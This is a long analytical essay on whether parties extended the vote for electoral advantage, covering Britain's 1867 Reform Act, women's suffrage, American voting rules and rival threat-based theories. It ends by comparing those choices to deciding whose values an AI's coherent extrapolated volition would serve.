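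In Spain, many republicans blamed women for the left's heavy defeat in November 1933, when women first voted in a general election. The Socialists fell from more than a hundred seats to about sixty, and the main Catholic party became the largest in parliament.

But much else had changed since 1931. The Socialists and republicans, who had mostly run together that year, mostly ran separately in 1933, and the right had organised and formed alliances. The electoral law gave most of a province's seats to the list that came first. Suppose the winning list takes eight of a province's ten seats and the runner-up two. If the left has 55 per cent of the votes and runs as one list, it wins eight seats. If it splits into lists with 30 and 25 per cent, the right wins eight with 45 per cent, even though no one has changed sides. Many anarchist workers also refused to vote.

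Women caused the left's defeat only if men alone would have elected a left-wing majority. The results cannot show whether they would have, because officials did not count women's ballots separately and women were about half the electorate in nearly every province. In February 1936 the left, mostly united again, won an election in which women also voted. Women may still have been more conservative than men in both years, but their votes did not make a left-wing victory impossible.

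### Why forecasts go wrong

A party can correctly predict which side a group prefers and still gain little from enfranchising it, because many of the new voters stay at home. Berlinski and Dewan estimate that doubling a borough's electorate reduced turnout by 7 per cent in 1868. *Enfranchisement, Political Participation, and Political Competition* reports that turnout also fell in India where more people had gained the vote, and cites a similar result for Italy's 1912 reform. An Italian district with one standard deviation more new voters (a typical difference between districts) had turnout about three percentage points lower. The newly enfranchised are the likelier explanation for the lower turnout, though some existing voters may also have stayed at home.

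American women also voted less than men in 1920. Morgan-Collins finds that the gap was nearly twice as large where the suffrage movement was weak. A politician who had seen big suffrage meetings in one state could therefore have overestimated how many women would vote in another.

Parties do not always try to bring new voters to the polls. *Competing for new votes* argues that newly enfranchised women were usually harder to mobilise than men, so politicians made less effort to reach them. Where each district elected one member, parties had most reason to seek women's votes in close districts. Under proportional representation, they had most reason to seek them in one-sided parts of a district, presumably because they could mobilise their own supporters there without also mobilising many of their opponents'. Separate turnout figures for men and women in Norway support the argument, as do figures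 from five elections in three other countries.

A party's rivals can also respond. After 1868, Disraeli hired the lawyer John Gorst to run a new Conservative Central Office, which helped local associations find candidates. In 1874 the Conservatives fought 63 seats that the Liberals had previously held without a contest. Berlinski and Dewan find that boroughs with many new voters again had more candidates that year, but most of the extra candidates were now Conservatives. A Liberal would have been wrong to expect the new boroughs to stay as uncompetitive as the old ones, even if the voters' sympathies had not changed.

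Rivals can change their policies as well as their candidates. Members of Congress from the states Morgan-Collins studied became more progressive after women gained the vote, and Democrats, who had been less progressive, moved most. But this happened only after the second election, and in the states with strong movements both parties at first became more conservative. Such a change is harder to find in Britain. Berlinski and Dewan compared how borough MPs voted in 1866 and 1867 on abolishing church rates, a tax that many poorer voters disliked. Of the 100 who had opposed abolition in 1866, 38 abstained the next year, but MPs were no more likely to drop their opposition if their electorates were about to grow a lot. This is a weak test because the 1867 vote was on 15 March, three days before Disraeli introduced his bill and two months before Hodgkinson's amendment.

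Forecasts often overstate how united a group is. Women were as divided as men, which is partly why Morgan-Collins stresses the suffrage organisations. These told women how their representatives had voted and encouraged them to think of certain laws as women's issues. In states without a strong organisation, having shared a legal disadvantage did not lead women to vote together.

New voters' loyalty to a party can also outlast the politicians who relied on it, or disappear quickly. Black Americans who could vote mostly supported the Republicans for decades after the Civil War, but in the 1930s many moved to the Democrats, the party that had once driven them from the polls in the South. In Ireland, the Liberals fell from 66 seats to 10 in a single election once voters could choose a Home Rule party. A party that extends the vote to win the next election may win it and still give its opponents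 a majority a generation later.

### Gratitude and resentment

Parties that extend the vote sometimes hope the new voters will reward them, and in Lawrimore and Denisenko's model, excluded groups are assumed to be capable of punishing those who obstructed them. The best direct test is Morgan-Collins's comparison of House members who had voted for women's suffrage with those who had not. In states with strong suffrage movements, where women were most likely to know their member's record, his vote on suffrage made no detectable difference to his election results in counties with more women.

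Members' votes on other issues did matter. Those who had not supported the Women's Bureau, a federal agency for women workers, did worse where there were more women, and so did those who had not supported larger pensions for veterans and their families. Only nine members had actually voted against the Women's Bureau, while about 170 others had failed to vote for it, so this is weak evidence that women punished members for opposing their interests. Women seem to have cared more about what a member would do for them next than about whether he had helped them get the vote.

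In Britain's 1868 election, the Conservatives did no better where more men had gained the vote, so the new voters do not seem to have rewarded them either. But those voters may not have known which party to credit, because a Conservative government had passed the 1867 Reform Act while Liberals and Radicals had proposed many of the changes that enfranchised them.

Black voters in the South are the strongest example of a group's lasting loyalty to the party that enfranchised it. Gratitude was probably part of the reason, but Southern Democrats were trying to take Black people's rights away, so Black men would have had good reason to vote Republican even without gratitude.

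### Recent American voting rules

Modern American laws rarely enfranchise a whole class, but researchers have much better data on their effects. In 1993 Congress required states to let people register to vote when they dealt with the motor vehicle office. The parties divided over the bill, and opponents accused its supporters of seeking a partisan advantage. According to Grimmer and Hersh, the political scientists Knack and White later found that the law had basically no effect on the balance between the parties.

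Restoring the vote to people with felony convictions is closer to a suffrage reform. About 4.6 million Americans, or roughly 2 per cent of eligible voters, cannot vote because of a conviction. Many politicians assume these people would vote Democratic, since the laws disproportionately exclude Black people. But only about a third of those excluded are Black, and only about a tenth of the whole group would be likely to vote.

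After Florida restored the vote to many former prisoners in 2018, 94 per cent of the Black former prisoners who registered with a party chose the Democrats, compared with 36 per cent of the others. If a state restored the vote to 100,000 people, a third of them Black, and a tenth of each group voted, there would be 10,000 new votes. If those voters chose between the two parties in the same proportions as in Florida, about 5,530 would vote Democratic and 4,470 Republican, a net Democratic gain of a little over 1,000 votes.

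Using the Florida figures, Grimmer and Hersh estimate that restoring the vote would help Republicans in nineteen states and Democrats in twenty-nine. The largest Republican gain would be 2,934 votes in Arizona, and the largest Democratic gain would be 9,261 in Virginia. A party that supported or opposed reform for electoral reasons would often choose the side that lost it votes, though seldom enough votes to change the result of an election.

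Laws that make voting easier change few election results, for the same arithmetical reasons that Grimmer and Hersh give for voting restrictions. In Orange County, California, automatic registration of people who moved within the county raised their turnout by about six percentage points, a large effect for a voting law. But movers were about 7 per cent of registered voters and had almost the same party preferences as everyone else, so the Republican share of the vote rose by only 0.006 percentage points.

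They also doubt that parties cancel out the effects of restrictive laws by working harder to mobilise the people affected. Even on generous assumptions, such a campaign among Hispanic voters in Arizona in 2020 would have brought the Democrats about 958 votes and the Republicans 337, in a state Joe Biden won by more than 10,000.

In *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, Berry, Cox and Haile (2026) combine individual turnout records for about 170 million registered voters in the House elections of 2016, 2018 and 2020 with local results to estimate which party each kind of voter preferred and how burdensome voting seemed to them. They define marginal voters as those who would start or stop voting if turnout changed by a few points. They estimate that a majority of these voters preferred the Republican in only 7 of 435 districts. In 72 per cent of districts, fewer than 35 per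 cent did.

They also estimate what would happen if states with loose voting rules made them about as strict as those in the strictest tenth of states, or if states with strict rules loosened them to match the loosest tenth.

| Change in Republican House seats | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules | +10 | +24 | +18 |
| Looser rules | −1 | −7 | −7 |

Under the stricter rules, the Democrats would probably not have won a House majority in 2020 and might not have won one in 2018. Looser rules would have helped them much less, because the states where turnout affects most seats already had loose rules. Republicans therefore had more to gain from making voting harder than Democrats had from making it easier.

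The two studies agree that the strict laws states have passed have changed few election results. Berry and colleagues suggest that this is because states have mostly adopted strict rules where they matter least. The studies differ over who is affected. Grimmer and Hersh find that voting laws often affect people who are fairly evenly divided between the parties, and that Americans with low incomes and no degree are now more Republican than other voters in thirty-four states. Berry and colleagues find that marginal voters, those close to not voting, lean strongly towards the Democrats almost everywhere. Both findings can be right because marginal voters are a different group from people who move house, have a criminal conviction or lack a degree.

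They also disagree about how much effect a set of laws could have. Grimmer and Hersh expect little, even when a state passes several restrictions at once. In Berry and colleagues' strict scenario, turnout falls from 70 to 65 per cent of registered voters. In a state with a million registered voters, that would be 50,000 fewer votes. If 65 per cent of those votes would have gone to Democrats, the Republicans would gain a net 15,000 votes, compared with the 240 they gained from the law in Grimmer and Hersh's imaginary state of a million.

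Berry and colleagues get their larger effect partly by comparing states with different rules, and they acknowledge that those states may differ in other ways that affect elections. Grimmer and Hersh rely more on studies of particular changes in law, which are probably a better guide to the effect of one new law. But few states have gone from very loose rules to very strict ones, so these studies are much less informative about a change that large.

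## How party calculation compares with other explanations

Parties that extended the vote often gained little from the new voters, so they may have had other reasons for doing it. Economists have worked out two rival explanations in detail. In one, the elite gives up power to prevent a revolution. In the other, most of the elite wants a larger electorate because politicians would then govern better.

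### Why promises of money may fail

Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to show why an elite that fears a revolt may not be able to prevent one just by giving the poor money. In the model, the poor can revolt successfully only in certain years, for example during a war or a depression. The elite will pay them in those years but has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, and the poor know this.

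Suppose a poor man earns £50 a year. Taxes and benefits could add at most £10, because higher taxes would drive people into work that the government cannot tax. A revolution would give him £56 a year from then on, even after the fighting destroyed much of the wealth he hoped to share. He would accept £60 a year instead. But if he gets the extra £10 only in years when revolution is a threat, and those are one in four, he can expect an average of £52.50, so he does better to revolt while he can.

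More generally, if a share *q* of all years is dangerous, the elite's payments bring his average income to 50 + 10*q* pounds, which is less than £56 whenever *q* is below 0.6. Giving the poor the vote makes the £60 permanent, because they are the majority and can set the tax themselves.

If three years in four are dangerous, the payments bring his average to £57.50, and the elite can keep the peace without extending the vote. The model therefore predicts that workers who are always well organised may get welfare instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski objects that Germany adopted broad male suffrage when it unified, so Acemoglu and Robinson need a separate argument that this suffrage was ineffective. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found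 that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little.

The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is reasonable because people become harder to exclude once they have formed parties. But the French assembly took the vote from many men in 1850, and Southern Democrats later took it from most Black voters. An elite can therefore take back the vote, although it is a more lasting promise than money.

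In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote works as a promise to the poor only if it makes them a majority of voters. Britain's 1867 Act left about two men in three without the vote. They say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform, but the poorest would still have to trust the people who got the vote before them.

The promise is weaker still if voters cannot safely oppose the rich. Przeworski (2010), in *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections*, finds that incumbents or their chosen successors won 92 per cent of 449 elections with public voting and 76 per cent of 1,937 with a secret ballot. Secrecy lowers an incumbent's chance of winning by 13 percentage points after he allows for differences such as income and the share of people who could vote. He counts 34 extensions of the suffrage in countries where voting was public. Voting stayed public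 in 23 of them, as it did in Britain in 1867.

### Sewers and favours

Lizzeri and Persico argue that most members of an elite can gain from a larger electorate even if nobody threatens them. Suppose a town has 100 voters, 40 of whom might change parties, and its government has £120 to spend. The government could give each of these swing voters a favour worth £3, or build a waterworks worth £1.50 to each person in the town. Politicians who need the swing voters will offer the favours, and the other 60 voters will get nothing.

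If the town enfranchises another 200 people and 40 per cent of the electorate are still swing voters, the same money buys 120 favours worth only £1 each. Politicians will then do better by promising the waterworks. Sixty of the original voters gain £1.50 each and forty lose £1.50 each, so a majority of the old electorate should support the extension. If 60 of the original 100 had been swing voters, most of the old electorate would have opposed it.

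In this theory, elites should become more willing to extend the vote when they badly need something that benefits everyone. British cities needed clean water and sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s. Cholera, which could spread from poor districts to rich ones, killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and another 14,000 in 1866–67, while parliament was debating reform.

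Changes in spending fit this explanation fairly well. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, water and roads. Poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This is some evidence against the view that the rich extended the vote as a way of promising the poor more money.

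Acemoglu and Robinson point instead to rising taxes and falling inequality. Taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent in 1927, but that period includes a world war, so the increase is weak evidence of what the 1867 Act did. Przeworski objects to this kind of evidence in general, because the measured delay between reform and changes in taxes or spending depends on which figures survive, and because changes that follow reform are not necessarily caused by it.

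*Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024) compares towns in England and Wales from 1867 to 1900, when the right to vote in municipal elections varied widely between them. Spending on public goods rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, but fell with further extensions once more than about half of adult men could vote. The rise supports Lizzeri and Persico, but the later fall suggests that an elite that wanted public goods such as sewers would have had reason to stop well short of universal suffrage.

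Even if extending the vote clearly changed spending, that would not show that politicians extended it for that purpose. Lizzeri and Persico name reformers who did want to reduce patronage, such as Lord Grey and Lord John Russell, but Grey's reform came in 1832, and the letters McLean quotes from 1866 are about splitting the Liberals.

### The argument over party competition

Acemoglu and Robinson's case against party competition as an explanation rests partly on election results. They cite the Conservative defeat of 1868 and a Liberal defeat in 1885, after the next extension of the vote. The second example is doubtful, because the Liberals won far more seats than the Conservatives that year, although they fell short of a majority.

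The 1867 Act added most voters in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak. Disraeli could have known this beforehand, so it counts against the idea that he was enfranchising his own supporters. But a party that wanted to stay in office or split its opponents might have accepted the same Act.

Acemoglu and Robinson have a stronger case outside Britain. In France in 1848, they argue, no part of the elite wanted universal male suffrage. The Republicans who took power were mostly middle class and gave way reluctantly to workers on the streets of Paris. In Germany in 1918–19, the army was in revolt and the economy was collapsing. In both crises, politicians could still try to limit their losses, but the hope of winning new voters does not explain why they extended the vote.

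Llavador and Oxoby reply that this criticism applies to theories in which politicians offer people the vote and expect their votes in return. In their own theory, parties look for allies on economic policy. They also object that Acemoglu and Robinson assume everyone in the elite has the same interests, so that only outsiders can bring about reform. Llavador and Oxoby think this is why so many of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples come from the early twentieth century, when workers had organised.

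The reply is sound because a lost election cannot refute a theory about policy. But it does not help much with Britain in 1867, which their model fits poorly. In his surviving letters from the time, Disraeli does not identify an economic policy that he hoped the new voters would support.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the theory that the middle class enfranchises workers to gain allies, because both groups want to tax the rich. They find few signs of this in Britain outside a handful of Radical MPs such as John Bright. Lord Elcho, one of the Liberal rebels of 1866, feared that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

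### Hyde Park

The National Reform Union, founded in 1864, and the Reform League, founded the next year, campaigned for a wider suffrage in Britain. On 23 July 1866, a month after the Liberal reform bill failed, the League marched to Hyde Park in London for a meeting that the new Conservative government had banned. The police had closed the gates, so the crowd pulled down the railings. In May 1867 the League defied another ban and met in the park, and this time the government did not try to stop it.

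The dates fit the threat explanation. Six days after the first disturbance, Disraeli proposed to Derby that they pass a reform bill quickly. Eleven days after the second meeting, Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite historians who thought the unrest was important. One of them, G. R. Searle, argued that it helped persuade the government to pass a reform bill of any kind as soon as possible.

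But in July Disraeli argued to Derby that a quick bill would leave Gladstone with nothing to campaign on. He may also have feared disorder and not mentioned it because Derby already shared that fear.

The threat of unrest explains why a reform bill was needed better than it explains why the bill that passed went so far. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Paul Smith, who thought Derby and Disraeli wanted to satisfy the agitation and win over "the upper strata of the working classes". Gladstone's £7 qualification would have enfranchised many of these better-off workers. Hodgkinson's amendment also enfranchised much poorer tenants, and competition for Radical votes in the Commons is a more specific reason why the government accepted it.

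The disturbances were also partly a result of party politics. Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated a reform bill in June, and the crowd marched to Hyde Park in July. The march probably would not have happened if the bill had passed.

Bond prices give some evidence of what investors believed. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, studied the yield on British government bonds, which rises when investors want a higher return for holding them. Investors saw increasing political risk before the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and yields fell afterwards. Yields also fell after the authorities suppressed two campaigns by the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote in the 1830s and 1840s.

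This makes it harder to claim that Britain's reforms were made without any threat. But if repression also calmed investors, the threat alone does not explain why parliament chose reform. Investors may also have been worried by other events, such as the collapse of Overend Gurney, a major London bank, in May 1866.

Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, criticise studies of single reforms for exaggerating the importance of riots. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what percentage of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, this percentage was more than fifty points higher for Liberals than for Conservatives. It was also ten to twenty points lower for MPs from very unequal constituencies than for those from very equal ones, whichever party they belonged to.

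Basu and colleagues conclude that politicians extended the vote only when doing so would hurt them less than keeping people out. They present this as evidence against the view that politicians extended it when they expected the new voters to support them. But in their own theory, Liberals are keener on reform because they expect more of those votes, so the findings seem to qualify that view rather than refute it. A wide gap between the parties could also reflect sincere disagreement about who should vote.

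The estimates also make the Conservatives' conduct in 1867 look unusual. Their members generally wanted a small electorate, but the party passed a bill that nearly doubled it. This fits a search for parliamentary advantage better than a plan to enfranchise supporters.

### Przeworski's worldwide test

Przeworski collected data on suffrage rules around the world since the beginning of representative government. He asked what conditions made an extension of the vote more likely in a given country and year, and examined extensions to poorer men separately from extensions to women. He left out countries where the rules differed from place to place, such as the United States, and cases where governments took the vote away.

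He measures the threat by the number of strikes, demonstrations and riots in a year. Extensions of the vote to poorer men were more likely when unrest was greater and when average income was higher. Both results are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, so chance alone would rarely produce them. His 2010 summary gives the direction and significance of the estimates, but not how much more likely reform became.

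The summary also reports that neither the prevalence of family farms nor the share of the population in the armed forces made a clear difference. The armed forces result counts against the theory that governments gave men the vote because they needed them as soldiers. However, in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues find a worldwide but complicated relationship between conscription and democratisation.

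Extensions of the vote to women followed what Przeworski calls a partisan logic. The longer abstract of *Conquered or Granted?* attributes them to electoral considerations, citing both statistics and politicians' explicit statements.

The test provides little evidence on several of the cases that matter most for partisan calculation. The unrest figures mainly cover the years after the First World War, so they cannot show whether riots influenced Disraeli in 1867 or whether the Chilean Conservatives faced a threat in 1874. The test also omits the United States and removals of the vote, such as those in France in 1850, although a party can change the electorate in its favour by excluding voters too.

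The link between unrest and reform could also run in both directions, as it did in 1866. Aidt and Jensen partly avoid this problem by using revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign of how threatened an elite felt, because a government's refusal to reform at home is unlikely to have started a revolution abroad. They find support for the threat explanation and some evidence that war led to reform. But news of a foreign revolution might also have changed what people thought was just, or encouraged opposition parties to demand more.

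Aidt and Franck (2025) review this research in *Democratization and the threat of revolution*. They describe the evidence from stock markets as mixed but find support for the threat explanation in many other studies. That explanation therefore has broader statistical support than any theory of party competition as an account of why poorer men gained the vote.

### How far the electoral argument reaches

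Acemoglu and Robinson do not attribute women's suffrage to the threat of revolution. They give more weight to changing social values, because they think votes for women made little difference to how much money went from rich to poor. British suffragettes bombed railway stations, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst thought parliament responded only to terror, but Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this amounted to a threat of revolution.

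Teele makes the electoral argument for women's suffrage, but limits it to countries where some men already had the vote.

| Path to women's suffrage | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Gradual: some men could vote first | 44% |
| Imposed by a colonial or occupying power | 28% |
| Universal: men and women gained the vote together | 15% |
| Hybrid: some men voted early, and everyone gained the vote after a change of regime | 14% |

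Teele's regional figures cover 177 countries, and 44 per cent of them would be about 78. She has shown that her argument could apply to these countries, but not that parties acted on electoral calculations in all of them. In Turkey, for example, women gained the vote without a large local campaign, so politicians had no mass movement from which to judge how women would vote.

Where a colonial power imposed women's suffrage, local parties may have had no say in it. The imposed path was most common in sub-Saharan Africa and in East Asia and the Pacific, while the gradual path dominated in Europe and the Americas. Most of the evidence for partisan calculation also comes from Europe and the Americas, so a theory built on it could easily seem more general than it is.

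### Why the causes are hard to separate

A threat changes what a party can expect to gain from reform. Suppose the governing party would lose ten seats under a reform. If nobody is demanding it, the party will refuse. But if protests create a 60 per cent chance that its rival will soon pass a version under which it would lose twenty-five seats, refusing means an expected loss of fifteen seats, so the party should pass its own bill. The party would not have acted without the protests, but it still decided by counting seats.

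Unrest can also change who sits in parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015) used the British reform of 1832 to test the threat theory, which holds that riots alarm the elite and that this alarm leads to reform. The pro-reform Whigs won a larger share of seats in 1831, and the Swing riots, in which farm workers had destroyed machinery, appear to account for about half of the increase. The riots therefore helped bring about reform partly by helping the Whigs win an election.

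*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the Whig reformers also gained a strong partisan advantage from the reform itself, because it reduced great landowners' power over elections. The paper finds that reform raised government revenue, and that the first large project this money funded was an expansion of the police. In that case the elite did not have to choose between concession and repression, because the concession helped to pay for the police.

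Politicians can see a large movement as both a threat and a source of votes. A hundred thousand people in a park could cause serious trouble, but they could also vote and persuade their neighbours to do the same. A minister who agrees to their demands might fear them, want their support, or both. In Teele's account, suffrage meetings inform politicians, but those meetings could also make refusal look dangerous.

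In *Dynamic Enfranchisement*, Jack and Lagunoff (2003) show mathematically that the explanations can share a single mechanism. In their model, the median voter of the existing electorate extends the vote when this leads other people to act in ways that benefit that voter, such as working harder, investing or not joining a revolt. A large benefit leads to a large extension. The model therefore allows for a series of partial reforms, like Britain's, without a different theory for each.

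If reform can happen for many reasons, the fact that it happened is weak evidence for any one of them. Choices that only one explanation predicts are better evidence. In Belgium in 1919, for example, the king and all the main parties had accepted equal suffrage for men, and deputies of every party faced the same danger of unrest. Yet the parties divided over women's suffrage according to how they expected women to vote. Outside pressure can explain why Belgian men got equal votes that year, but not why Catholics supported women's suffrage and Liberals resisted it.

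The table applies the same approach to the main cases. A forecast is strong if politicians recorded beforehand which side the new voters would favour. Outside pressure means pressure from people without the vote or from organisations campaigning for them. The case for partisan calculation is best when the forecast is strong, outside pressure is modest, and both sides acted in line with the forecast. Canada in 1917 and the French Senate in 1922 come closest to meeting these conditions. The wish to win new voters explains Britain's 1867 Act poorly, and Spain's 1931 reform passed with the votes of socialists who had reason to fear it.

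| Case | Recorded forecasts | Expected gain | Outside pressure | Opponents' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1867 | Weak: the number of voters, not their party | Staying in office and dividing the Liberals | Strong | Gladstone supported the decisive amendment |
| North Germany, 1866–67 | Strong: monarchist results | A weaker liberal opposition and an advantage over Austria | Weak | Liberals welcomed it but wanted more weight for property |
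| Chile, 1874 | Weak | Rural votes that officials could not block | Weak | Anticlerical Radicals supported it |
| Black men in the United States, 1867–70 | Some | Votes in the South and the border states | Strong | Democrats opposed it |
| Colorado, 1893 | Weak | Populists hoped for loyal women voters | Strong | Republicans were divided |
| Nineteenth Amendment, 1918–20 | Weak, except for Southern fears about Black women | Credit for the reform, or avoiding blame for blocking it | Strong | Most resistance came from Southern Democrats |
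| Canada, 1917 | Strong: soldiers' relatives would back the government | Votes for conscription | Some | Liberals opposed it |
| Belgium, women, 1919–21 | Strong: Catholic gains | More Catholic votes | Strong for men, weaker for women | Liberals and socialists blocked the general parliamentary vote |
| French Senate's refusal, 1922 | Strong: gains for the Catholic right | Radicals hoped to avoid losses | Some | Most conservatives supported reform |
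| Spain, 1931 | Strong, mainly from opponents | Likely for the right, doubtful for the socialists | Some | Most Radicals opposed it |
| Britain, 1928 | Some: Conservative losses | Avoiding blame for a broken promise | Some | Labour supported it |

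## Whether the choice of whose values an AI serves would follow the same logic

Parties that changed the franchise decided whose wishes a government would have to consider. People who design AI systems could face a similar decision. If a very powerful AI will act on people's values, someone has to choose which people, and that person may be able to guess what each group wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) contains the best-known proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do with people's wishes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

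Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do the same for everyone, and on harder questions. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act where those wishes agree. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI starts from. In Yudkowsky's version, it consists of all living humans.

CEV is only a starting procedure, since people's extrapolated wishes might be for a different procedure or a larger base. Yudkowsky would let the people in the first base decide whether to admit chimpanzees, for example. That base would be like an existing electorate, which can let others in or shut some of its own members out. He accepts that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the design,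 because programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world themselves.

### Why start with everyone alive

Yudkowsky thinks programmers have no right to a larger say in an AI's values than anyone else. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the design. If everyone asks a designer to favour them personally, the requests cancel out. He therefore proposes to ignore whom each request names and look for a general policy that people could recommend to one another.

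He tests this on an imaginary team of al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually careful and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same AI. They cannot expect him to build it around Islam, but he might agree to include the whole world, so they should include the whole world too.

The programmers in this story still make a forecast. They notice that only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the AI to extrapolate people's wishes far enough that they expect everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how enemies might agree on a base, but they could still have a partisan reason to argue about how far to extrapolate.

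Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives several reasons not to include other mammals. Their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and including them could make a mistake permanent. If people would come to care about animals after more thought, people's own extrapolated wishes would protect the animals. Animals also do not sponsor the project and cannot get angry about being excluded. The dead cannot get angry either, and if it would be fair to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard, living people's extrapolated wishes can bring him in later.

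The argument about who can complain is closer to the threat explanation of suffrage than to partisan calculation, because it favours those who could cause trouble if left out. But the base also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who could not cause any. Arbital's reasons for including them are that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. The last reason resembles McConnaughy's programmatic enfranchisement, since the purpose of including them would be to please people who are already included.

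*Aligned to whom?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by advocates of CEV, describes all living humans as "the obvious default coordination point", though not an ideal base. People who disagree about almost everything else might still accept it.

### Animals and digital minds

Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single set of values for an AI to discover, so designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The extrapolation base determines standing, and standing is the closest equivalent of the franchise.

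In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes a much wider base for CEV that includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. He compares the usual version of CEV to one that starts only from men's wishes. Men might decide, after enough thought, to give women's interests equal weight, but if they did not, women would have no protection. Supporters of a "family vote" asked American women to rely on men in much the same way.

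Moret thinks animals would be in a worse position than the women in his comparison, because people generally care less about other species than about other humans. He cites factory farming as evidence. He fears that a civilisation with a superintelligence could spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations that contain suffering minds. If those beings joined the group whose values the AI serves when they came into existence, their wishes would count against these outcomes.

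Moret's argument is moral, but it depends on his prediction that the new members will oppose suffering strongly enough to change what the AI does. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, parties also give people the vote because of the policies they will support, but for the parties' own benefit.

Digital minds would make it much easier to change the base, because people could create them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers mass-produced minds that might have far stronger claims to resources and influence than humans have. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds could outnumber humans because people could create them much faster than humans reproduce. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that if AI systems have standing, someone could dominate the count by copying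 the software onto more machines.

A party that wanted more supporters usually had to find them among people who already existed. There were exceptions, such as the Irish landlords who created forty-shilling freeholders, but building a hovel or dividing a farm takes time. If a bloc of 45 faces a bloc of 55, eleven copies of a mind that agrees with the smaller bloc would give it a majority. The larger bloc could then make copies of its own.

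Moret proposes that an AI should, at any moment, follow the wishes of the beings that exist then. If it instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could succeed by creating enormous numbers of minds that were easy to please. Under Moret's rule, the existing beings in effect choose which minds the AI creates, knowing that it will then follow those minds' wishes too. Moret thinks they would not hand control to minds with trivial wishes. That may be so, but a majority could still create minds that agreed with it and make its lead permanent.

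### Thirty new members

Suppose an AI will settle a question by counting the wishes of 100 people, of whom 55 want one answer and 45 want another. Its designers could add 30 more people, all of whom would probably side with the smaller group. With their support, that group would win 75 to 55, so it wants them added and the larger group does not.

Now suppose the thirty will all take the same side, but nobody knows which. The two blocs should still disagree about admitting them. The smaller bloc gains, because it goes from certain defeat to an even chance of winning, but the larger bloc gives up a certain victory for the same even chance.

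The result depends on the thirty voting together. If each of them chooses a side by tossing a coin, the smaller bloc has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting the 21 or more it needs to win. The bloc still has a reason to admit them, but a very weak one.

| What the blocs know | A smaller bloc's estimated chance without the newcomers | With the newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty will join the smaller bloc | 0% | 100% |
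| All thirty will take one side, equally likely to be either | 0% | 50% |
| Each of the thirty will choose independently at random | 0% | About 2% |
| Neither which bloc is larger nor which side the thirty will take | 50% | 50% |

The incentive disappears only in the last row, where neither bloc knows whether it is ahead, so neither can tell whether it needs help. For the incentive to disappear, the blocs must also not know whom the newcomers would support. A bloc that did not know its own size but knew that all thirty newcomers would support it would still want to admit them.

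This assumes that the AI counts wishes like votes, which CEV may not do. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The bloc of 45 might therefore win without any new members if it cared much more about the question. It might also want to admit five people who felt strongly rather than thirty who hardly cared.

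He also suggests that the AI should need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. If it needed 80 per cent agreement to act, neither bloc could get its way with the original 100 people. Adding the thirty to the larger bloc would bring it to only 65 per cent, and adding them to the smaller one would bring it to 58 per cent, so neither bloc would gain anything from changing the base.

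But Yudkowsky had second thoughts about this protection as he wrote. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every change would trap people in the programmers' first design, so he considered allowing the procedure to be entirely rewritten after a sufficiently strong win. A bloc that expected to be close to such a win could gain a great deal from a few more members.

### How well the comparison holds

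The designers of an AI would have interests of their own, and Baum lists several ways they could favour them. The simplest is to give standing only to their allies. They could also phrase questions to get the answers they want, or combine answers in a way that gives their supporters more weight, as gerrymandering does. Baum observes that American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia match their electoral interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii did earlier.

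Designers could also get the result they wanted without choosing an obviously unfair rule. They could defend counting everyone alive, leaving out people below some moral standard, or giving more weight to strongly held views. Baum warns that designers could work out which defensible option was most likely to produce that result and then justify it on principle. Parties that set an age or income test for women had similar room to choose. Outsiders would struggle to detect the motive, because designers who had chosen honestly would give the same justification.

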